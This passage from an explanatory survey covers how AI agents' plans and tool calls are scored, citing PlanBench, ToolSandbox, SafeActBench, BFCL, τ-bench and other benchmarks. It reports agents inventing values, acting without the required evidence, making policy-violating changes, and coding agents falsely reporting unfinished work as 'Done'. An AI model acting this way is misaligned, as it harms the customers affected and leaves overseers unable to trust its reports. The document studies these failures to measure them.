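Both checks (A and B) have to come before the refund (C), and the last two steps (D and E) need the refund number. The order within each pair doesn't matter, so there are four valid orders: ABCDE, BACDE, ABCED and BACED. A tester who records one of them and requires the same sequence rejects the other three.

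The number of valid orders grows quickly with the number of independent steps. Any n such steps have n! possible orders, so six independent lookups can be done in 720 different orders.

Looser matching helps only partly. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse maps and other spatial data, uses three levels of strictness. The loosest checks whether the agent used the reference's tools in any order. The next counts how many of the reference's steps appear in the right relative order, much as ROUGE-L does with words. The strictest matches the sequence from its first step. Here are the three scores for a run identical to the reference ABCDE, another valid run, and a run that issues the refund before checking anything:

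| Agent's order | Valid | Any order | In order | Exact, from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | yes | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| B A C E D | yes | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| C A B D E | no | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |

The careless run gets the same any-order score as the careful ones and a higher in-order score than a valid run. None of the three scores reflects which steps depend on which.

A tester can also list several valid routes. The evaluation library *AuditKIT* (2026) scores the run against the closest one. According to its documentation, such scores measure adherence to the reference, not success at the task, and a list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, combines sequence matching with a check of the final database because neither is enough alone. Lookups don't change the database, so the final state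 can't show whether the agent made them.

### Checking whether a plan works

A tester doesn't need a reference plan if software can work out what a plan would do. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, took this approach from classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. A classical planning problem has an initial state I, a goal G and a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds, add(a), and deletes, del(a). Starting from the initial state, the validator checks every action and updates the state:

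$$s_0 = I, \qquad \mathrm{pre}(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = \big(s_{t-1} \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_t)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_t), \qquad G \subseteq s_n$$

A plan of n actions is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

In one problem, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. The reference plan takes four steps: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, which added two steps. Its plan doesn't match the reference, but the validator accepts it because the goal is true at the end. If the shortest plan matters, the tester can also check whether the plan is optimal, as a separate PlanBench task does.

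GPT-4 solved only 34.3% of PlanBench's basic block problems in 2023, and results like this led many researchers to conclude that language models could not plan. Current models can write valid plans for much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems and checked every plan with a validator. The new block problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, and the best classical planner in the study solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

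Grading against a reference plan can make planning results harder to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that on four kinds of PlanBench problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 to 99% without help, while GPT-5.4 solved only 7 to 49%. An LLM judge compared each plan with a reference plan, both in ordinary language, and the researchers warn that such judges are brittle. The grading may partly explain GPT-5.4's low scores, since the older GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 harder problems when a validator checked its plans.

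### What a written plan leaves out

All these tests are single-turn, and with a validator they are a good measure of how well a model writes plans. But the validator can work out every state in advance only because the problem specifies all the initial facts and the effects of every action. This means the model has nothing to find out and nothing unexpected can happen.

In the refund example, the plan ABCDE is valid if both checks turn out as expected. If the agent finds at step A that a colleague has already refunded the charge, continuing would pay the customer twice. A written plan could include a branch for each result, but six yes-or-no checks can produce up to 64 combinations, and the plan would still have no branch for a result that nobody had thought of.

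PlanBench includes a replanning task, in which the prompt describes a partly completed plan, reports an unexpected change, and asks for a new plan. GPT-4 solved 48.1% of these block problems, a higher share than it solved without an unexpected change. But because the prompt states what has changed, the task doesn't test whether a model would notice the change. An agent has to notice it from an error message or an odd search result, or think to check for it.

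To test this, the tester has to run the agent and accept different routes. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, do so with milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The setting for mobile service changes to "on".
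2. The agent searches the contacts for the recipient, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the function that sends messages, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

An agent that tries to send the message, gets a connection error, turns the service on and tries again can still get full marks. The scoring software rates from 0 to 1 how well each moment of the run matches each milestone, then assigns milestones to moments in the way that gives the highest average rating while respecting the required order. If a minefield event occurs, the whole run scores 0. In one example, GPT-4 needed the current time but had no tool for finding it. It made up a time and used it in a calculation, which counted as a minefield event.

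Milestones are fair only if every good run has to pass through them. A milestone for searching the contacts, for example, would be unfair if the user had typed in the phone number, because the agent would have no need to search. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes milestones hard to produce in large numbers.

Their results also show why avoiding forbidden events is not enough. GPT-4o had the best average score, 73.0, but scored only 42.0 on tasks made impossible by a missing tool. Mistral 7B, a small open model, averaged 29.8 but scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks, because it often failed to recognise when to call a tool. An agent that does nothing triggers no forbidden events, so a test of restraint also has to check whether the agent investigated before deciding not to act.

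### SafeActBench: evidence before action

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built such a test. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. It checks whether an agent has found the evidence for an action before taking it. If R(a) is the set of facts that an action a requires, then

$$a \text{ is supported} \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a$$

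An agent needs evidence about the specific item in question. Reading that one charge is $49.99 does not establish the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal.

The benchmark has five kinds of case. In 86 static cases, the model only judges a proposed action and answers "allow", "block" or "defer". In 175 cases, the agent should investigate and then take no action. Another 131 require one action, 132 require a chain of actions in which later ones may use earlier results, and 132 require a branching workflow that the agent can complete in any valid order. The non-static cases require about six lookups on average. A program replays each run and passes it only if it meets every requirement.

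The study, published in October 2026, paired five models with two harnesses each. One was the harness associated with the model's family, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the other was a common harness built in the evaluation framework Inspect. Each of the ten pairs attempted every case three times. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Model and harness | All cases | Static judgement | Investigate, don't act | One action | Chain | Branches |
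|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 67.2 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 63.4 | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 65.4 | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 61.0 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 63.0 | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 57.5 | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
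| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 66.0 | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 63.9 | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 37.7 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 41.0 | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 with ZCode ties for the best score on static judgement and has the worst score overall.

Most failures began before the action. When the right decision was not to act, agents stopped with the investigation unfinished in 22 to 63% of runs, depending on the pair. In the single-action cases, agents acted too early in 37 to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act, before they had all the evidence. When they had all the evidence, nine of the ten pairs succeeded in 93 to 100% of the runs in which they tried to act, and the tenth in 83%. Those cases may have been easier, but carrying out a single action was not the main difficulty.

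Longer workflows also failed partway through. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It completed the first three steps, but the system rejected the last step because the agent had not read a required legal rule.

The scoring is strict. In another case, Claude Opus 5 searched for proof that a customer had cancelled a subscription, found none, and correctly made no refund, but it scored 0 because it reported "block" instead of "defer". An agent can therefore fail a case that calls for no action without doing anything unsafe.

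The rules for what counts as evidence seem reasonably sound. Reviewers checked 300 of the program's verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action and disagreed with 5. An early version of the program rejected four valid routes because of a date-handling error, which the researchers fixed before the final runs.

An agent that acts too early may still take the right action, so Lin and colleagues tested whether missing evidence matters by removing one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. No amount of searching could then justify the action. The three pairs they tested still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the affected tool at some point, so it usually looked in the right place but acted anyway. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference.

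### How the harness changes the result

The harness also affects performance. On the same 570 cases, leaving out the static ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did 4.4 percentage points better with its own harness than with Inspect, while GLM-5.2 did 6.8 points worse. The other three models did 2.8 to 4.7 points better with their own harnesses, but the confidence intervals include or touch zero.

Similar failure rates can come from opposite errors. GLM-5.2 failed 68% of the single-action cases with ZCode and 69% with Inspect. With ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of cases and almost never failed to act. With Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%. A developer would need to make the agent more cautious with ZCode and less cautious with Inspect.

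Lin and colleagues also tested software that automatically collects evidence before a workflow and checks the form of the agent's proposal. GLM-5.2's success rate with ZCode on chains rose from 12.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that finding the evidence had been its main problem there. The other nine pairs gained only 0.3 to 5.1 points over all cases, so a better search procedure isn't always enough.

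### Judging an action and completing the task

The table uses different cases for the static and interactive tests, so some of the gap in results could come from one set being harder. Lin and colleagues therefore gave three pairs the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. In the static form, the model received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permitted. In the interactive form, the agent had to find the evidence, work out the action and carry it out.

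| Model and harness | Judged correctly | Completed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95% | 52% | 43 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97% | 28% | 69 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% | 66 |

Every proposed action in the static form was correct, so a model that always approved would have scored 100%. But each pair also rejected all 24 actions in a separate set where the details were wrong, so the models were not simply approving everything. The two forms still differ in several ways, and the comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

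A second, balanced comparison removes some of these differences. It uses three versions of each of 33 tasks: one with a correct proposed action (the right answer is "allow"), one with a wrong detail in the action ("block"), and one with a decisive record missing ("defer"). A model that always approves therefore scores 33.3%. The agent receives the proposed action in both forms. In the interactive form, it has to find the evidence itself, but only its decision counts towards the score.

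| Model and harness | Static | Interactive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 100.0% | 94.9% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 94.9% | 72.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 99.0% | 93.9% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 97.0% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 94.9% | 81.8% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 73.7% | 83.8% | −10.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had gaps of 8.0 and 11.1 points on the tasks with complete results. There is no estimate for Qwen3.8-Flash because too many of its runs failed for technical reasons.

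The two unusual results come largely from badly formatted answers, which counted as wrong. Claude Opus 5 with Inspect gave 24 such answers in the interactive form and 5 in the static form. Without them, it was right in 72 of 75 interactive cases and all 94 static ones, a gap of 4 points. GLM-5.2 with Inspect gave 23 badly formatted answers in the static form and 1 in the interactive form. Excluding those reverses its result, to 96% static and 85% interactive. The correction is rough because it leaves different cases in each form.

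So the gap of 43 to 69 points seems to greatly overstate how much worse models judge an action when they have to gather the evidence themselves. Most of the gap probably comes from working out the action, carrying it out, and completing every required check first, all of which the balanced comparison leaves out. The effect of the required checks partly reflects how strict the test is, since an agent can reach the right decision without reading every record on the tester's list. A static test can show that a model recognises a justified action, but not whether it will wait for the justification before it acts.

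### The same household tasks, recorded and live

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with assistants for smart glasses. The assistant sees what the wearer sees and gives spoken guidance. In the test, a second model plays the wearer and acts in a simulated home or workplace, and software checks whether the objects end up in the required states. The 120 tasks are divided into six groups of 20. One planning task is to help a cook serve guests with different allergies within 30 minutes, using one oven and one pan.

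For the static version, the researchers stopped each recording just before the assistant had to respond and asked one question about it. An LLM judge compared the reply with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage success rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which did best in the live test, and the average for the eight models that took both versions.

| Task group | Fable 5.1, static | Fable 5.1, live | Eight models, static | Eight models, live |
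|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 65 | 25 | 48 | 19 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 45 | 20 | 44 | 13 |
| Helping blind users | 65 | 30 | 53 | 31 |
| Warning of mistakes | 75 | 50 | 68 | 28 |
| Finding objects | 50 | 40 | 47 | 26 |
| Decisions | 70 | 85 | 65 | 61 |

The planning tasks give the most useful comparison because their static question requires the complete plan. In the guidance tasks, the static question requires only the next instruction, which is easier than getting every instruction right. Fable 5.1 wrote an acceptable plan for 13 of the 20 planning tasks but guided the person through only 5.

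On decision tasks, static and live scores are almost the same on average, and Fable 5.1 did better live. Many of these tasks depend on a single judgement, such as adding up the price of a milk order from a price list. In a live run, the assistant can also ask the person to move closer or turn a package round to show its label. It can't do this with a recording, so a static test can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

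The simulated person doesn't seem to account for the low live scores. With a perfect assistant, the simulated person completed every task. On 36 of the tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded 13 times with the simulated person and 15 or 16 times with each of three real people.

But poor planning is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest serious mistake in each failed live run, and in 70 to 86% of cases, depending on the model, that mistake was misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. Such a mistake affects only one answer in the static test, but in a live run it can carry over into later instructions.

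## Tool calls: comparing an action with a reference action

Until the tool runs, a tool call is only short, structured text with a function name and arguments, and there are far fewer good ways to write one than to write a summary. This let benchmark writers extend single-turn evaluation to tool use. They give the model a request and a list of function descriptions, take one output, and compare the call in it with a reference call.

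### From the function name to the result

Suppose a support agent has to refund charge C2, and the reference call is issue_refund(charge="C2", amount=49.99). A tester can check the model's call in four stages:

1. The function name. A call to cancel_order fails.
2. The form of the arguments. Software must be able to read the call, and the argument names and types must fit the function's description. A missing bracket fails, and so does an invented argument such as "priority".
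3. The values. A refund of charge C1 is well formed but goes to the wrong charge.
4. The result. The tester runs the call and compares what it returns with the expected result.

*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) scores structure and exact match separately, which helps developers tell a model that writes malformed calls from one that picks wrong values.

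Running a call and comparing its result with the reference result can accept a correct call that looks different from the reference, but it can also accept a wrong one. If charges C1 and C2 are both $49.99, an agent that looks up the amount of the wrong charge still gets the right number.

### The Berkeley leaderboard's match

The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues describe its main method, abstract syntax tree evaluation, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). A syntax tree represents a call by its parts, with the function at the root and the arguments as branches, so differences in spacing or in the order of named arguments don't affect the comparison. The method works for thousands of functions because it doesn't have to run them.

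The reference lists the accepted values for each argument. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a library that runs the test, includes an item where the task is to find the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The reference accepts only 10 for the base and 5 for the height, but the model can write the optional unit as "units" or leave it out.

Let a be the model's call, r the reference call and V the set of accepted values for each argument. The match is

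$$\text{match}(a, r) = \mathbf{1}[\text{name}(a) = \text{name}(r)] \cdot \prod_{j} \mathbf{1}[a_j \in V_j]$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The product covers every argument in either call. An invented argument has no accepted values, so it makes the whole match 0. For an optional argument, "left out" counts as an accepted value.

Some items need several calls. If A is the set of calls the model made and R the set of reference calls, then over N items

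$$\text{Exact call accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the calls in } A_i \text{ and } R_i \text{ pair off one to one, each with match } 1\big]$$

Definitions of a match differ slightly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) requires every reference call to be present and correct, which does not rule out extra calls. *UniACE* (2026), which restates BFCL's rules as instructions for an LLM judge, requires the same number of calls as the reference.

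Argument F1 gives partial credit. If the model's call has c arguments, the reference has r, and k agree in both name and value, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{c + r}$$

with 0 for a wrong function. This is the formula for ROUGE-1 F1 with arguments in place of words. A refund of the right amount to the wrong charge scores 0.5, which is generous for a mistake that makes the call useless. Argument F1 is better for diagnosing a model's errors than for deciding whether it can be trusted with refunds.

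### What the match catches

Matching is cheap and needs no judge, and the same output always gets the same score. (The model's output may still vary. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) notes that processing prompts in batches makes open models' answers vary even at a temperature close to 0.)

Matching reliably finds wrong functions and invented arguments. BFCL also includes requests that none of the available functions can serve, where the right response is to make no call. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on a cleaned set of examples improved its multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but also made it more likely to call a function when none was suitable. Its accuracy at recognising such requests fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on BFCL's curated prompts.

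A quick test of single calls is also a good way to find faults in the software around a model. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, cite a case where one model's BFCL score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 after a change to the adapter connecting the model to the test. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which adapts the benchmark to the UK government's evaluation software, is meant for this sort of check before more complex tests.

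### Six hard cases

Matching calls against a reference is less reliable when there is more than one good way to act, or when the value of a call depends on what happens before or after it. The table applies when the tester ignores the order of the calls but requires the same number as in the reference.

| Case | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls with the same effect | The model searches for restaurants in "NYC", the reference in "New York" | False fail |
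| One batch call for three single calls | One weather request lists three cities, the reference makes three requests | False fail |
| Harmless extra lookup | The agent also reads the refund policy | False fail |
| Date in another format | "5 December 2026" for "2026-12-05" | False fail, if the function accepts both |
| Right call at the wrong moment | The agent issues the refund before checking that the charge is a duplicate | False pass |
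| Error that calls for a retry | The refund call is correct but times out, and the agent gives up | False pass |

The last case can also produce a false fail if the agent does retry, because it then makes two refund calls where the reference has one, and the tester may count both.

Testers can prevent many false failures by accepting more values or converting dates to a standard format before comparing them. They need to know the function well, though, because a date format that one booking system accepts may cause an error in another.

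False passes are harder to prevent because nothing is wrong with the call itself. Correct-history scoring catches some badly timed calls, such as a refund issued at a step where the reference action is a lookup. A better matching rule doesn't help assess a retry if the test ends before the error message arrives.

Some testers ask an LLM judge whether two calls are equivalent. The judge in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) accepts "NYC" for "New York" because both searches would return the same restaurants. *PluginEval* (2026) gives its judge the reference calls and tells it not to add requirements and not to accept a call merely because it looks plausible. Using a judge prevents some correct calls from being marked as failures, but the judge can also be wrong.

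### CONFETTI: partial credit for text arguments

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer match. A small model scores how closely each text argument agrees with the reference, while numbers and other values are marked right or wrong. The researchers cut 109 conversations into 506 items, each with a correct history. Annotators played both user and agent in these conversations, which involve 86 APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another).

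The best of the eleven models, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 40.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.5%. These are models from 2024, so the scores say little about current ones. The benchmark is more useful here for how it scores chains of calls. To find out how many holiday days an employee has left, for example, the agent may first need to look up the employee's ID. The score for a chain of J calls is the product of the scores for the separate calls:

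$$\text{chain score} = \prod_{j=1}^{J} m\big(a_j,\, a^*_j\big)$$

Before each call, the model receives the correct earlier calls and their results. Even with this help, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.5% on chains of two calls.

Partial credit suits a free-text argument such as the description of a technical fault. It is riskier for names and codes, because two similar customer names can belong to different people.

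### From matching calls to comparing states

The third version of BFCL added conversations in which the functions actually run, in simulated file systems, trading accounts and other environments. According to Liu and Han, the multi-turn part of the current fourth version has 800 conversations, each with a scripted user and a reference list of calls for every turn. The scorer runs both the model's calls and the reference calls, and compares the results after each turn.

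Let s be the state of the model's environment after turn j, s* the state after the reference calls, O the values returned to the model so far, and O* the values returned to the reference in that turn. The turn passes if

$$s_j = s^*_j \quad\text{and}\quad O^*_j \subseteq O_{\le j}$$

The first condition checks changes to the state, such as a new file or an order for shares. The second checks what calls return, which is needed for lookups because they don't change the state, but it applies to other calls too. The model also fails a turn if it makes no call where the reference makes one, and it must pass every turn to pass the conversation.

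These rules fix some of the hard cases. An extra lookup does no harm, and the model receives error messages and can try again within the turn, although EvalScope sets a limit of 20 steps. But one batch call in place of three single calls may still fail, because its combined result doesn't match any of the reference's three separate results. *Switchcraft* (2026) points out that an unnecessary call that changes the state can also make the model fail a turn it had already solved.

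False fails remain, and Liu and Han mention models that reach the goal by another sequence of calls, write a value in another notation, or finish a job one turn before the script expects it. For example, copying a file and deleting the original can leave the same files as moving it, but these calls may not return what the reference call returned. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 BFCL runs by the model MiniMax-M2.7, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. Causes included differences in punctuation, differences in parts of the state irrelevant to the task, and runs that ended before the agent could correct a mistake. The researchers propose their own benchmark as a better alternative, so they have some interest in finding faults, and the 20% disagreement rate comes from one model.

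### Single-turn and multi-turn scores for the same model

Patil and colleagues report that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still have trouble with memory and long tasks. The difference can be very large for small models. The fine-tuning study ran the same model on both parts of BFCL's fourth version, before and after training on the cleaned examples:

| BFCL score | Before | After |
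|---|---|---|
| Simple Python calls | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Single-turn requests from real users | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 21.9% | 26.6% |

Some of the drop occurs because a conversation passes only if every turn passes. If the model passed each turn independently 76.5% of the time, it would pass only 26% of five-turn conversations.

Single-turn and multi-turn scores can also move in opposite directions. Another version of the model, trained on the uncleaned examples, lost 57 points on curated single-turn prompts but gained 9.5 points on the basic multi-turn category. BFCL's overall score can hide such changes because it combines them. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) reports that BFCL's fourth version gives 30% of the weight to single-turn items, including those that call for no action, 30% to multi-turn conversations, and 40% to web search and memory.

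Larger models also score low on some multi-turn tests. In Liu and Han's runs, GPT-5.4 passed 34.0% of the 800 conversations, a lower rate than two open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. This odd ranking led them to examine the scoring.

### When the right action is to ask

Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories include a turn in which either the user leaves out a necessary detail or a required function is unavailable. According to the benchmark's task definition, the model should ask for what is missing. However, the reference list for that turn is empty, and the scorer skips the turn.

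In one BFCL conversation, the user wants to buy shares but doesn't say in which company. For that turn, a model gets no credit for asking and no penalty for guessing and placing an order, though the order may spoil the final state later. The script supplies the company in the next turn whether or not the model has asked, but it has no replies to further questions, so a model that then asks for confirmation instead of placing the order fails the whole conversation. BFCL used to check that models made no call in turns with missing information, but its developers removed the check after eight days in 2024.

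Every such conversation has a twin in another category with the information intact. Liu and Han used 223 of these pairs to measure whether models act at the right time. They counted only attempts to change something, such as placing an order, and ignored lookups:

$$\text{Decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{acts} \mid \text{complete}) + P(\text{holds back} \mid \text{incomplete})\big)$$

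A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never acts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Official score, incomplete versions | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
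| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.4 ranks sixth on the official score and first on decision accuracy. Its lead is small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top six models overlap, so the table doesn't establish that it makes the best decisions. But the official scores of those six models span 26 points, while their decision accuracies are within five points of each other.

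Liu and Han then instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. It acted more often both when it should and when it shouldn't, so its decision accuracy hardly changed. When they instructed Gemma-4-31B to ask first, its decision accuracy improved by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories.

GPT-5.4 deserved some of its low score. In about 55% of the conversations that it passed only with the new instruction, it had previously stopped making calls too early, often after receiving the missing information. The official score measures fairly well whether an agent keeps making the calls it needs, but someone choosing an agent to trade shares would also want to know how often it guesses.

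### Scoring against a recorded list of calls

A tester without a simulated environment can compare a finished run with a recorded list of calls. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, the documentation of an evaluation library, offers two main scores. Tool-call accuracy is the share of arguments that match, but it drops to 0 if the functions are not the expected ones in the expected order. (An option lets the tester ignore the order.) Tool-call F1 always ignores order and counts a call as correct only if its name and all its arguments match:

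$$P = \frac{\text{matching calls}}{\text{calls made}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matching calls}}{\text{reference calls}}$$

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference has two calls, one to look up order 881 and one to refund $49.99 on charge C2. Charge C1 is the customer's legitimate payment. The table averages argument accuracy over the two calls.

| Run | Accuracy, strict order | Tool-call F1 |
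|---|---|---|
| Same calls as the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also reads the refund policy | 0 | 0.80 |
| Also refunds C1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Refunds C1 instead of C2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Looks up the order and stops | 0 | 0.67 |

Neither metric accounts for what a call does, so strict-order matching scores refunding the wrong charge much higher than reading the policy, and F1 gives an extra lookup the same score as an extra refund. F1 reasonably ranks the agent that stops above the one that refunds the wrong charge, but only because the second agent made an additional call that didn't match.

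Even simple metrics need checking. An example in the Ragas documentation has one extra tool call, with a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The documentation gives the F1 as 0.67, but its own formula gives 0.80.

### ToolBench and the problem of live tools

Live functions, unlike simulated ones, change over time. ToolBench, a large benchmark from 2023, let models call thousands of real online APIs and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether they had completed the tasks. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the test some months after its release. All four combinations of model and search method they tried had lower pass rates than in the original paper. Only 44.4% of the API calls they tested still worked. Some of the rest failed because a service had disappeared or required authorisation, so a model could fail even when it made the right call.

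The judge was unreliable too. It first decided whether a task was solvable, and if it thought not, the agent passed automatically. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks with two methods, three times each. One followed a single line of reasoning, and the other could go back and try alternatives. These are the averages of the three runs:

| | Single line of reasoning | With alternatives |
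|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34% | 51% |

The second method seemed far better, but it solved only slightly more tasks. Most of its apparent advantage came from the judge labeling more of the same tasks unsolvable.

StableToolBench replaces the live APIs with a virtual server. The server first looks for a stored response to the same call with the same arguments. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores the new response for later runs. StableToolBench also uses three models to select a fixed set of 765 solvable tasks from the original 1,100, and replaces GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. *ParaTool* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

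The new scores are more repeatable, but an invented response may not match what the real service would return. The published margins of error are also too narrow for comparing agents, because the researchers ran each agent once and repeated only the grading. The two main metrics also rank the models differently. With the method that tries alternatives, the late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 passed 62.2% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo passed 60.6%. When the judge compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo won 70.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 won 59.8%.

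## Side effects: what the answer text does not show

Tool calls can break the fourth condition, that the model's work has no effect beyond its output. A tester therefore has to distinguish what the agent says it did, what it did, what the task asked for, and what else changed.

Agents A and B both reported the refund, but the payment records show that only Agent B issued it. That check covers only the refund. Agent B could also have cancelled another customer's order, and its reply would read the same.

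### Reports that don't match the work

Agents sometimes report more than they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false or unsupported claims into types, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had created a new branch in the project's main repository, while the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The requested change was missing, and the project had a branch that nobody had asked for. (The 69.3% is a share of the unfaithful claims, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work.)

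*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and modify other agents, compared the modified agents' claims with logs of their effects, stored data and output files. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, these records contradicted at least one claim. It also checked the coding agents' own final reports on other tasks. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In this small sample, agents' admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success.

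Testers can't rely on the tools' error messages to reveal wrong changes to the data. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a low-cost agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 78% of its failures, the data ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The tools carried out any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. These mistakes showed up in neither the agent's report nor the tool results, so the tester has to examine the data.

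### Comparing the final state with a target

τ-bench, with its simulated shop and airline customers, made this kind of outcome check popular. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score each run as follows:

1. The software loads a database, which is the same at the start of every attempt at the task.
2. The agent calls tools and talks to the simulated customer, which follows written instructions.
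3. When the customer ends the conversation, the software compares the database with a target state, which is the state that the correct data-changing calls would produce.
4. It also searches the agent's replies for facts that the customer needed.

The reward multiplies the two results:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical, and the second is 1 if the replies contain every required fact. Each factor is 0 otherwise.

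In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change is to return the bottle and refund her credit card. The agent's replies must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", but it can otherwise word them freely and look up anything.

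Because the whole database has to match, an unwanted change fails the run, even if the tester never thought of that particular mistake.

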